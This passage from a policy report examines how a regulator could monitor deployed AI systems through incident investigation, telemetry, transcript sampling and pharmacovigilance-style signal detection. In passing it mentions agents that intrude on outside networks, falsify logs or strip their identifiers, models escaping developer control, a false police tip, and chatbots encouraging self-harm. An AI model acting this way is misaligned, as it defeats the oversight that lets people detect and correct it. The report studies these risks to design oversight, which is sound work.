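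None of the AI laws discussed here creates such a body. GovAI notes that the EU regime does not require independent outside investigations. The FRONTIER Act would make the Under Secretary review every developer's incident report, but its reporting provisions don't include a power to order an investigation. LawAI proposes giving that power to California's Office of Emergency Services, which could compel records and testimony, direct a developer to answer specific questions, examine its systems with outside experts and publish the results. Using an existing office would be quicker than setting up a new agency. But the same office would both receive and investigate reports, so companies might report less openly.

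An investigator with a small staff also has to choose its cases. It could take every incident in which a model caused serious harm or escaped from its developer's control, along with a few near misses that look new or keep recurring. A formal rule requiring it to investigate the worst cases would make it harder for a government to ignore an incident at a favoured company. Staff would need some discretion over the other cases, since nobody can predict what a new kind of failure will look like.

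GovAI wants developers to plan a fix for each failure, someone outside the company to check that they carry it out, and the lessons to reach the rest of the industry. LawAI would let the state send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness. Anthropic searched its test transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A confidential alert about the RubyGems attack in May might have prompted that search two months earlier.

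## What usage and system data the regulator may see

A regulator that relies on incident reports learns only about problems that somebody noticed and reported. To look for problems itself, it needs telemetry, the data that a running AI system produces about its use and behaviour. The unauthorised network traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May 2026 is one example.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort monitoring data into integration and usage, application usage, and incidents and impacts, the same three categories as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They add that the model's host (the company whose servers run it, not necessarily the developer) usually holds the integration and usage data.

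The categories are most useful together. Suppose job applicants complain more and more about unfair rejections. Application data might show that employers use AI to screen CVs, and integration data that most of the screening products run on the same model. A regulator with only the complaints would investigate the employers one by one.

### From version records to the model itself

The table lists seven kinds of data, roughly from least to most intrusive. The first two belong mainly to the integration category and the next four to application usage, although filter alerts and action logs can also be evidence of an incident. The last, direct access to the model, lets the regulator produce new evidence. It comes last because it reveals the most about the company, though it doesn't have to reveal anything about users.

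| Data | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and version records | Which model, filters and tools were running when something went wrong | How people used them | Developer or host, and deployer for its own settings |
| Aggregate usage | Fast growth, or an industry's dependence on one model | Individual misuse | Host, and application maker for purposes of use |
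| Safety-filter alerts and account bans | Attempts at known kinds of misuse | Misuse that the filters don't recognise | Whoever runs the filters, usually the developer |
| Agent identifiers and action logs | What an agent did, in what order and for whom | Actions outside the logged tools | Developer, deployer and owners of the tools |
| Machine-made summaries of conversations | New and unexpected uses | Rare uses and exact wording | Developer or application maker |
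| Sampled transcripts | What the model said and what led to it | Most rare events, and what the user did next | Developer or application maker |
| Direct access to the model | How the model behaves in situations the regulator chooses | What real users do with it | Developer, or anyone if the weights are open |

Version records are easy to provide and contain almost nothing private. If complaints about an assistant triple on 3 March and the developer changed its filters on 2 March, the regulator can start by examining that change. Totals are also easy to provide. Stein and colleagues suggest asking for usage by industry, using the codes that government statisticians already use, and for the number of minutes each month that a model is unavailable. Downtime matters once hospitals or banks depend on the model.

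Records can help a regulator only with questions that somebody planned for. In June 2026, export controls that applied only to foreign nationals ended public access to two Anthropic models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Developers need not record every user's nationality, which would be a heavy burden for a rare order, but a regulator should decide before an emergency which distinctions it is likely to need.

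Filter alerts are hard to interpret because their number can double when misuse doubles or when the developer makes the filter more sensitive. Stein and colleagues also warn that a company that has to report misuse has a reason to detect less of it. The regulator can measure how much misuse the filter catches by sending it test requests. If the filter catches 80 out of 100, and the tests resemble real misuse, the regulator can estimate from 800 genuine alerts that there were about 1,000 attempts.

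An agent identifier is a code attached to an agent's requests that shows which company is responsible for the agent. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An identifier could have cut the tracing time to minutes, but only if the network attached it, because an agent that falsifies its logs could also remove its own identifier. Action logs record each tool the agent used, when it used it, who gave permission and what the result was. Some logs also include the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of information.

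### Summaries in place of transcripts

Developers can study conversations without having people read them. Anthropic described one system for doing this, called Clio, in 2024. A model reads each conversation and notes its topic and task. Software then groups similar notes, and a model writes a title and short description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another automated check looks for remaining personal information. Analysts see only the groups that remain.

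Analyzing many conversations together can reveal patterns that no single transcript would. Anthropic used Clio, its tool for this kind of analysis, to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, though each conversation looked harmless. The company has since used similar methods to study how AI affects work and how programmers use its agents. OpenAI has published a study of ChatGPT in which software classified the messages.

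A regulator that saw usage summaries from only one company could badly misjudge what people use AI for. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares figures from several services. Computing and mathematics accounted for 36 per cent of use on Anthropic's Claude website, 52 per cent among software developers connecting to Claude directly, and 6.5 per cent on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, though the studies cover different dates and measure use differently.

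Clio protects privacy by leaving out groups below a minimum size, which can hide rare misuse from a safety regulator. If the minimum were 1,000 users, a group of 20 people asking for help with a pathogen would not appear in the results. The company also chooses the questions, and the summarising model can make mistakes. A regulator should therefore set some of the questions itself and plant artificial conversations to check whether the summaries include them. It would still need filters that flag individual cases of rare and severe misuse.

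### How many conversations to read

A regulator that reads a random sample of transcripts will usually find common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a problem occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no example is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example, this must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* conversations. A problem that affects one conversation in 1,000 therefore requires a sample of about 3,000, and a one-in-a-million problem requires about 3 million.

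Reading 3 million conversations at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 55 people. Finding one example would show only that a problem exists. To estimate its frequency to within about 20 per cent, the regulator would need around 100 examples. If the problem occurs in one in a million conversations, that would require a sample of about 100 million.

If officials read a random sample of 3,000 conversations and find no cases of a particular problem, they can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. On a service with ten million conversations a day, there could still be almost 10,000 cases a day.

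Filters greatly reduce how much officials have to read. Suppose ten of those ten million conversations are dangerous, and the filter flags eight of them along with one in every 1,000 harmless ones. About one in 1,250 of the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations is then dangerous, so officials would need to read fewer than 4,000 to find one. But the filter misses two dangerous conversations, which make up only one in five million of those left unflagged. Finding one by random reading would take a sample of about 15 million, more than the service handles in a day. The regulator would have to learn about those two in other ways, for example from victims or from testers who try to get past the filter.

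These figures assume that cases are spread evenly. But one person may be behind fifty of them, so it is better to sample accounts and look at each account's conversations together. Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations, but people planning crimes are unlikely to donate theirs.

### Sending every record to one place

A regulator can collect companies' records in one place, or leave the records where they are and send the companies questions. The largest example of central collection is the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks orders for shares and options across the American markets. Brokers and exchanges must record each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order, and send in these records by 8 a.m. the next day. A central processor checks the records by noon, and the companies have until the third day to correct mistakes. The processor links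 the events in each order, so that by the sixth day regulators can follow the order from start to finish.

Older systems could not do this because they covered single markets or only completed trades, while some kinds of manipulation involve placing orders and cancelling them before anyone trades. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency adopted the rule for the new system in 2012 and approved a plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not report the system complete until July 2024.

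The system also grew far beyond the plan, which was for 14.6 trillion records a year. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events. The SEC had estimated running costs of about $56 million a year, but the 2025 budget was $248 million. After a series of cuts, the 2026 budget is $156 million.

The industry has fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The temporary replacement splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, and is already being challenged in court. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

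In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations now share responsibility for it and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the securities industry trade body SIFMA, blames the overspending on the present governance. SIFMA has an interest in the outcome, since its members would no longer pay for the system directly.

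AI conversations would be a much smaller collection than the audit trail. Ten million a day is 3.65 billion a year, about one for every 42,000 events in the trail. Even a billion agent actions a day would be less than 1/400 of the trail's volume. Volume is therefore a minor obstacle compared with content. A trade record has standard fields such as price and time, whereas a conversation can contain anything, including a medical history or a company's plans.

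### Sending the question to the records

The FDA's Sentinel system, which monitors the safety of medicines, leaves patients' full records with the health insurers and hospital groups that hold them. These data holders keep the records on their own computers in a common format. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes heart attacks, its staff define the question precisely, for instance how many new users had a heart attack within 90 days, compared with new users of a similar drug. A coordinating centre turns the question into a program and sends it to the data holders. Each of them runs the program behind its own firewall, reviews the result and returns totals, which the centre combines.

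An AI regulator could ask developers how often their agents try to make payments over $10,000 without a person's approval. Suppose developer A finds 40 cases in 2 million agent tasks, B finds 300 in 3 million, and C finds 20 in 1 million. The overall rate is 60 per million tasks, but B's rate is 100 per million, while A's and C's are both 20. The regulator now has a reason to question B without having seen any customer's records.

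Developers would first have to agree on what counts as a task, a payment and an approval. Similar agreement took years in healthcare, even though hospitals and insurers already used standard codes for diagnoses and drugs. AI developers have no such codes, so the regulator should probably start with a few simple events.

The risk of dishonest answers is a bigger problem. An insurer has little reason to hide the side effects of another company's drug, but an AI developer would be answering questions about its own product. Supervisors would need to check some of the totals against the original records, which they could do during examinations. They could also plant test events and check whether the totals include them.

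Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If one query counts the people in a small town who asked about a disease and a second counts the same people except for the town's only dentist, the difference shows whether the dentist asked. Data holders can withhold very small counts or add random noise, but either measure may hide a handful of dangerous cases, as in Clio.

Central collection suits data that are standardised and not very private: version records, total usage, filter alerts, numbers of bans and a register of agent identifiers. Distributed queries suit action logs and the content of conversations. Neither method helps much with direct access to the model, which requires a secure connection and computing power for the regulator's tests.

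A criminal may use three developers' models for different steps of an attack, so that each developer sees only something harmless. If each developer reported only its own totals, the regulator couldn't connect the steps. The audit trail solves a similar problem by giving each customer a code. The broker scrambles the customer's social security number, and a separate, isolated system scrambles the result again, so the regulator can follow one customer across several brokers without knowing the customer's identity. If the trading looks suspicious, officials ask the broker for the customer's name.

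AI developers could share codes for suspicious accounts in the same way. Many users give only an email address, which they can easily replace, so a payment card or a verified business identity would be a better basis for the codes, at least for the most capable services.

### What public data can show

A regulator can learn some things without asking the companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has monitored the tools that people publish for AI agents, for example. A tool lets an agent do something outside the model, such as search a database or send an email. Most developers connect tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

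Stein searched two public collections for programs that offer such tools and found 73,338 candidates. A language model removed the false matches, which left 19,388 programs with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by whether they read information, help with reasoning or act on the world. People who checked samples agreed with this sorting 81 per cent of the time. Download counts, available for about a fifth of the programs, gave a rough measure of popularity.

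Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take actions rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. The number of programs that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a shift towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse. These figures come from a collaboration with the Bank of England, which could use them to decide which companies to question. A regulator can also watch public tools for early signs of features that AI companies may later add. A volunteer released a tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

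The method does not cover private tools, and a download does not show that anyone used the tool. It also reveals little about general-purpose tools such as web browsers, which an agent can use to order groceries or to attack a website. General-purpose tools made up half of downloads by the end of the study. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents make their own tools as they need them. This may happen soon, since 62 per cent of the new programs in February 2026 showed signs of AI assistance in their code.

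Governments can fill some of these gaps with ordinary statistical surveys. Stein and colleagues point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics can already compel businesses to answer surveys and receives totals from payment companies. An AI regulator could get industry-level usage data this way without new powers over developers.

### What European law already allows

The EU's AI Act gives authorities several of these kinds of access, with separate powers for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those the act lists as especially sensitive, such as AI used to decide university admissions. These systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can obtain the provider's logs by reasoned request. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform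 after sale. National authorities can ask for documentation and training data, and for source code if other evidence is not enough.

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

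These powers are strong on paper, but none gives officials a continuous flow of data, so officials have to know what to ask for. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Many agents may never have to keep these logs, because an agent that books travel or writes software is not necessarily high-risk.

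Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise the division of enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office. If a bank's agent misbehaves, a national authority may question the bank while the AI Office questions the model's developer. The two would have to combine their evidence quickly to find out whether the model or the bank's settings caused the problem. Perez proposes that the law give supervisors and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they would need before stopping an agent. This right would be more useful if it covered every company involved.

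### Privacy, secrets and theft

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a government. If they believe officials are reading their conversations, some will stop asking about their health or legal problems, and those with something to hide will move to open-weight models that nobody monitors. This is a good reason for the regulator to start with usage totals and ask for transcripts only when it has a specific suspicion.

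American search law supports the same conclusion. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. An AI regulator that demanded customer records without allowing an objection would risk losing a similar case. Courts permit more intrusive inspection in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms, but they have not decided whether AI is one of them. Critics raised the same objection to the audit trail, arguing that collecting investors' personal details violated the Constitution.

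Stein and colleagues observe that competitors could use usage figures by industry or region to find new customers, and that attackers could learn what works from details of misuse. The regulator can publish combined figures after a delay and keep the rest confidential. If it kept everything secret, outside researchers could not check whether it had overlooked something or grown too close to the companies.

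A central store of private data also attracts thieves. The American Securities Association has led opposition to the Consolidated Audit Trail's data collection, and its head called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened such complaints. The SEC dropped social security numbers from the system in 2020 and the remaining names and addresses in 2025 and 2026.

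Removing names would protect AI users less than it protects customers in trading records. A trade without the customer's name reveals little about that person, but someone who pastes a doctor's letter into a chatbot has put a name, an address and a diagnosis into the text. Software can delete many of these details but will miss some. The safest approach is for the regulator not to collect transcripts, or to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies.

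The same concern should limit how long companies keep their logs. Data in the audit trail may now be deleted after three years, and some of its bulkiest records after six months. For AI, companies could keep version records and totals for years, since these reveal little about anyone. They need to keep action logs for longer than it takes to discover a problem, which was more than two months for the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The EU's six-month period would have covered that case, but a year would be safer for agents that handle money or control equipment. Ordinary conversations could be deleted after about a month unless a filter had flagged them. Once a company discovers an incident, it should have to stop deleting related records, or it could delay its investigation until the evidence was gone.

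## Finding dangerous patterns in reports and data

A regulator has to notice which reports and usage data point to the same danger. Drug regulators have long done this, and they call it pharmacovigilance. The FDA's database of suspected drug reactions goes back to 1969 and has grown by over a million reports a year since 2012, according to *Assessment of the real-world safety profile of vedolizumab*. An AI regulator can borrow most of the method but will have worse data.

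### From a report to a decision

Suppose a patient has a heart attack a month after starting a new drug, and the doctor reports it. Staff record the drug, the dates, the patient's age and the outcome. They also note whether the doctor suspects the drug or merely lists it among others the patient was taking. They then code the event using MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same thing.

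The patient and the manufacturer may report the same heart attack, so staff also look for reports that match in age, date and drug, and merge them. Otherwise, three reports about one patient would satisfy the usual screening rule, which requires only three cases.

Software then searches for drugs that appear with a particular event unusually often. When it finds one, reviewers read the individual reports to see whether the event began after the patient took the drug, whether it ended when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether another illness explains it better. If they are still worried, they can use a larger study, for instance of the insurance and hospital records that the Sentinel system can query. The FDA then decides whether to change the drug's label, restrict its use, warn the public or, in rare cases, remove the drug from the market, as *Five years of safety profile of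 bevacizumab* describes.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The screening step usually uses the proportional reporting ratio, which compares an event's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed it using Britain's Yellow Card database of suspected side effects.

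The calculation needs only four numbers and is not specific to medicine. Suppose a regulator has received 21,000 reports about AI models, and some of them describe an agent that deleted files without permission.

| | Deleted files | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

If *a* of the *n* reports about one model concern the harm, and *c* of the *m* reports about the other models do, the ratio is (*a*/*n*) ÷ (*c*/*m*). Deleted files make up 3 per cent of the reports about model A and 0.5 per cent of the rest, so the ratio is

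3% ÷ 0.5% = 6.

Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four numbers differ from what chance would produce, and chance alone gives a value of 4 or more about one time in 20. Model A's value is about 93, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Chance findings become a bigger problem when software tests every model for every kind of harm. With 50 models and 200 kinds of harm, there are 10,000 pairs, and more than 200 could show a large enough excess to pass the chi-squared test by chance. The other two conditions would remove many of these. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan, keeps all three conditions and adds a statistical correction for the number of tests.

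Evans and colleagues tried the method on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain. It produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70 per cent were side effects doctors already knew about, and 13 per cent probably came from the illness itself. That left about 80 signals for people to investigate, or roughly five per drug over three years.

### Why a ratio of 6 is not six times the risk

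The ratio leaves out how much people use each model. Suppose people have had 1 billion conversations with model A and 2 billion with all the others. Model A then has 30 reports of deleted files per billion conversations, fewer than the others' 50. Its ratio is high only because its users report so few other problems. The European Medicines Agency, which screens with the same ratio, calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting", a term that describes an excess in the reports, which may not reflect an excess of harm.

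Unrelated complaints can hide a real signal. If a billing error brought in 9,000 reports about model A, reports of deleted files would fall to 0.3 per cent of the model's total and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Screeners can avoid this by leaving out complaints unrelated to safety. A harm that every model causes is harder to find, because the ratio stays near 1 however much damage the models do. A regulator has to compare each year's rate with the previous year's to find it.

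### How much drug monitoring catches

Most drug reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and checked how many had been reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent. For serious reactions it was only slightly lower, at 85 per cent in studies of particular drugs and particular severe effects. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction that doctors are unlikely to miss. Only 4 per cent of 674 episodes were reported to the national monitoring programme.

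Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for under-reporting, because estimates of the unreported share vary too much. If 94 per cent of reactions go unreported, there are about 17 reactions for each report. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, which means anything from about six reactions per report to 50.

Under-reporting distorts the ratio less than the totals. If users report 6 per cent of every kind of harm for every model, the missing 94 per cent cancels out. The ratio becomes misleading when some harms attract more reports than others. A front-page story about model A deleting files might triple the reports of that harm, and a ratio of 1 would rise to nearly 3 without any change in the model. *Gastrointestinal toxicity of targeted cancer therapies in the United States* lists this kind of stimulated reporting and duplicate reports among the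 FDA database's weaknesses.

Despite these gaps, drug regulators keep finding dangers that the trials missed. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them, or 32 per cent, had led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a label) or a public safety communication. Only three were withdrawn. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and a frontier AI developer would have replaced its model many times in that period.

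Drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated route or close to its deadline later had safety events about twice as often as other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved on that route from 2011 to 2020 later needed a safety action, half of them within 2.2 years. Cancer drugs are unusually toxic, so this rate can't fairly be compared with that of other medicines. But a regulator that lets AI models onto the market after weak tests should plan to find more safety problems afterwards and hire enough people to handle them.

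The FDA's handling of its signals is less reassuring. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) traced 603 potential signals that the agency published from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413, and 78 per cent of those led to action, nearly always a change to the label. The study also looked for outside support for the signals from 2014 and 2015. Published research was relevant to 57 resolved signals but supported the FDA's action in only 17. Sentinel had assessed four signals, and its findings supported the action in none of them.

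The FDA may have had evidence that it did not publish, or it may have acted on thin evidence. Thin evidence can be enough to add a sentence to a label, which does little harm if it turns out to be wrong, but it would be a poor reason to shut down an AI model that hospitals depend on. An AI regulator therefore needs a better confirmatory step than the FDA appears to have, judging from this record.

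### Four years of Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for about four years after the first serious warning. Merck launched it in 1999, and a trial the next year found a fivefold increase in heart attacks compared with an older painkiller, naproxen (Walling, 2005, *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*). Merck's researchers attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA added the cardiovascular risk to the label in April 2002.

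Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. According to NEJM Clinician, a placebo-controlled trial had shown significantly more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took the drug for longer than 18 months. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

Even with so many patients, the reports did not settle the matter much sooner because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a single report cannot show whether the drug caused one. After the withdrawal, an FDA official told Pink Sheet (2004), a trade publication, that trial data allowed a certainty that "you just don't have" with reports from the market.

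People still dispute whether Merck should have known about Vioxx's risks earlier. Researchers later pooled Merck's 30 placebo-controlled trials of the drug, 21 of which had finished by December 2000. HealthDay reports that in those 21 trials, the rate of deaths and cardiovascular events among patients on Vioxx was 2.18 times the rate among patients on placebo. Merck called the methods flawed, and MDedge notes that all the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing the company.

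The delay is instructive whichever side is right. In 2000 there were two explanations for the same result, and a comparison with a placebo could have distinguished them. The answer came only in 2004, from a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps.

An AI regulator could often find out in days whether a new version of a model gives more harmful answers than the old one. It could send the same recorded requests to both versions in a test environment, where no user would get hurt, and count the harmful answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one harmful answer in 1,000 to two, at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need to send about 23,500 requests to each version. Most of the work would be in judging the answers. Slow effects on people, such as any isolation caused by months of flattery from a chatbot, would require studies of users,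 which could take as long as a drug trial.

### A million alerts for 900 real cases

Developers' safety filters produce far more alerts than people file reports, and nearly all of the alerts are false. Suppose a service handles 1 billion interactions, 1,000 of them harmful, and its filter flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The filter would produce 900 correct alerts and about 1 million false ones.

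| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real, even though the filter classifies 99.9 per cent of interactions correctly. Reading every alert, at two minutes each, would take 18 people a year.

The total number of alerts is also nearly useless as a warning. If the real harm doubled, the filter would raise another 900 alerts, but a count of a million typically varies by about 1,000 in either direction by chance.

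A second filter can check what the first one flags. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, about 10,800 alerts remain, of which 810 are real. Officials would then find a harmful case in every 13 or so alerts they read, but the filters would miss 190 of the original 1,000 cases instead of 100. The improvement also depends on the filters making different mistakes, but two filters trained on similar examples will tend to raise the same false alarms.

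Grouping the alerts by account may help more. If 30 accounts were behind the 900 real alerts, each would have about 30 alerts, whereas an ordinary user sets off a false alert only once in 1,000 interactions. Officials could begin with the accounts that have ten or more. Some of these will belong to crime novelists or security researchers, so a person still has to review them, and a criminal who opens a new account for every request will not stand out.

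### What makes AI reports harder to use

AI has no equivalent of MedDRA. One company might file a deleted database under "data loss", another under "unauthorised action" and a third under "software fault". If the 30 reports about model A were spread evenly over 15 such labels, each label would have two, below the minimum of three cases. It would help to record separately what the system did, what harm followed and who suffered it, so that an analyst can search by any of them.

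Language models can do much of this coding from a written description if people check samples. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used one to pick out relevant incidents from a public database. On two test questions, the model's choices fell within the range of disagreement among human reviewers. This result is encouraging, but the test was far too small to rely on.

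Another problem is that frequent updates can hide a faulty version. Suppose a developer releases ten weekly versions of its model and one has a fault. Deleted files make up 3 per cent of the reports about the faulty version and 0.5 per cent of those about the rest. If each version gets the same number of reports and the regulator files them all under the model's name, the combined share is 0.75 per cent and the ratio is 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the software would raise no signal. Reports therefore need a date and, if possible, a version number. Splitting them by version leaves fewer in each group, so analysts should also group them by anything the versions share, such as a filter or a payment tool.

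Since few laws yet require reports, researchers mostly work from public databases built on news stories. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions and human editors, had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles, had 9,218. An incident gets into either database only if somebody notices a harm, connects it to AI and tells people about it, and usually a journalist has to write it up too. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American teenager therefore has a good chance of being recorded, while a credit model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has almost no chance.

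Incident counts can be too high. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit months later may be counted as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases where chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, thoughts of suicide or self-harm in Americans. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

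### Separating exposure from harm

Reported incidents can increase because a technology has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because people have become more willing to report. To deal with the missing usage figures, Mengesha and colleagues also propose estimating exposure (the number of opportunities for a harm to occur) separately from the harm itself, and comparing how each changes from one period to the next.

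The analyst starts with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then classifies the problem by how exposure and harm per exposure are changing. If both are rising, the problem is "escalating" and needs urgent attention. If exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, it is "mitigating". If exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, it is "concentrating". If both are falling, it is "receding". If the evidence is too poor, the analyst does not classify the problem.

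Their main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI had published the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, about 0.15 per cent, and the share of undesired answers from successive models. The researchers extended both figures to every chatbot to produce these estimates.

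| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The third row suggests that chatbots were getting safer per conversation but harming more people in total, because use grew faster than the safeguards improved. A regulator that looked only at the second row would conclude that chatbots were getting worse. After allowing for errors in the estimates, the researchers gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6 per cent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 per cent and "escalating" 9.8 per cent.

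The evidence that chatbots became safer is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's rate of undesired answers, so the third row is just that rate, averaged over the year. The finding therefore depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models, which the researchers applied to competitors that published nothing comparable. OpenAI also measured the rate on conversations it described as challenging, so the totals for harm are probably too high. A regulator could replace these estimates with real figures by asking each developer for them.

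The method works poorly for deliberate misuse. Criminals do not disclose their attempts, and failed attacks mostly go unreported, so there is no good measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. The method also cannot discover a new kind of harm, because the analyst has to name the harm before counting it.

### Who notices first

If companies monitored their own systems well, they would often find problems before anyone else. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of this in public records. They used software to search reports of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026, for evidence that companies had followed nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks. They excluded scams and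 other malicious misuse.

In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, the software found no sign of the post-sale monitoring that the AI Act requires. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 456 of the 480 incidents, or 95 per cent, and the companies discovered the other 24 through their own monitoring. The system was recalled, suspended or removed in 57.5 per cent of cases, but usually after the harm had happened.

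These figures do not show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents predate the AI Act, and its monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems, for which the EU has postponed the rules. News stories seldom describe a company's internal monitoring, so a story that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that there was none. Incidents that a company catches and fixes early may never reach the news, which makes outsiders seem better at detecting problems than they are.

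The most striking comparison is even weaker evidence. Mumtaz and colleagues report that 87.5 per cent of incidents found internally showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3 per cent of those found by outsiders. But their test for compliance took into account how the incident came to light. Much of the gap therefore comes from the test itself, because a company that found a problem through its own monitoring had already supplied evidence that it was monitoring.

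The study does support keeping good channels open for outsiders, since outsiders brought so many of the publicly known failures to light. In medicine, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* similarly argues that newer methods, including AI, do not replace clinicians' reports, because many signals begin when a clinician decides that an event might matter.

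### Deciding what to look into first

With thousands of reports and perhaps a million alerts, a regulator needs rules for what to investigate and how soon. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews how other industries collect reports of harm and warns that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with minor complaints. It recommends that mandatory reporting begin with a few clearly defined, severe events and expand later. It also makes sense to prioritize severe events when sorting the reports and alerts that come in. A workable set of rules might look like this.

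| Signal | What officials do first | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One credible report of a death, stolen model weights or an agent outside its developer's control | Call the developer and tell it to preserve its logs | Same day |
| Similar unexplained events at two unconnected organisations | Compare technical details and ask developers to search their logs | 3 days |
| A serious harm passes all three screening thresholds | Read the reports, merge duplicates and ask for usage figures | 7 days, with a test of the model within 21 |
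| Reports or filter alerts fall sharply while use does not | Ask what changed and send test requests to the filter | 7 days |
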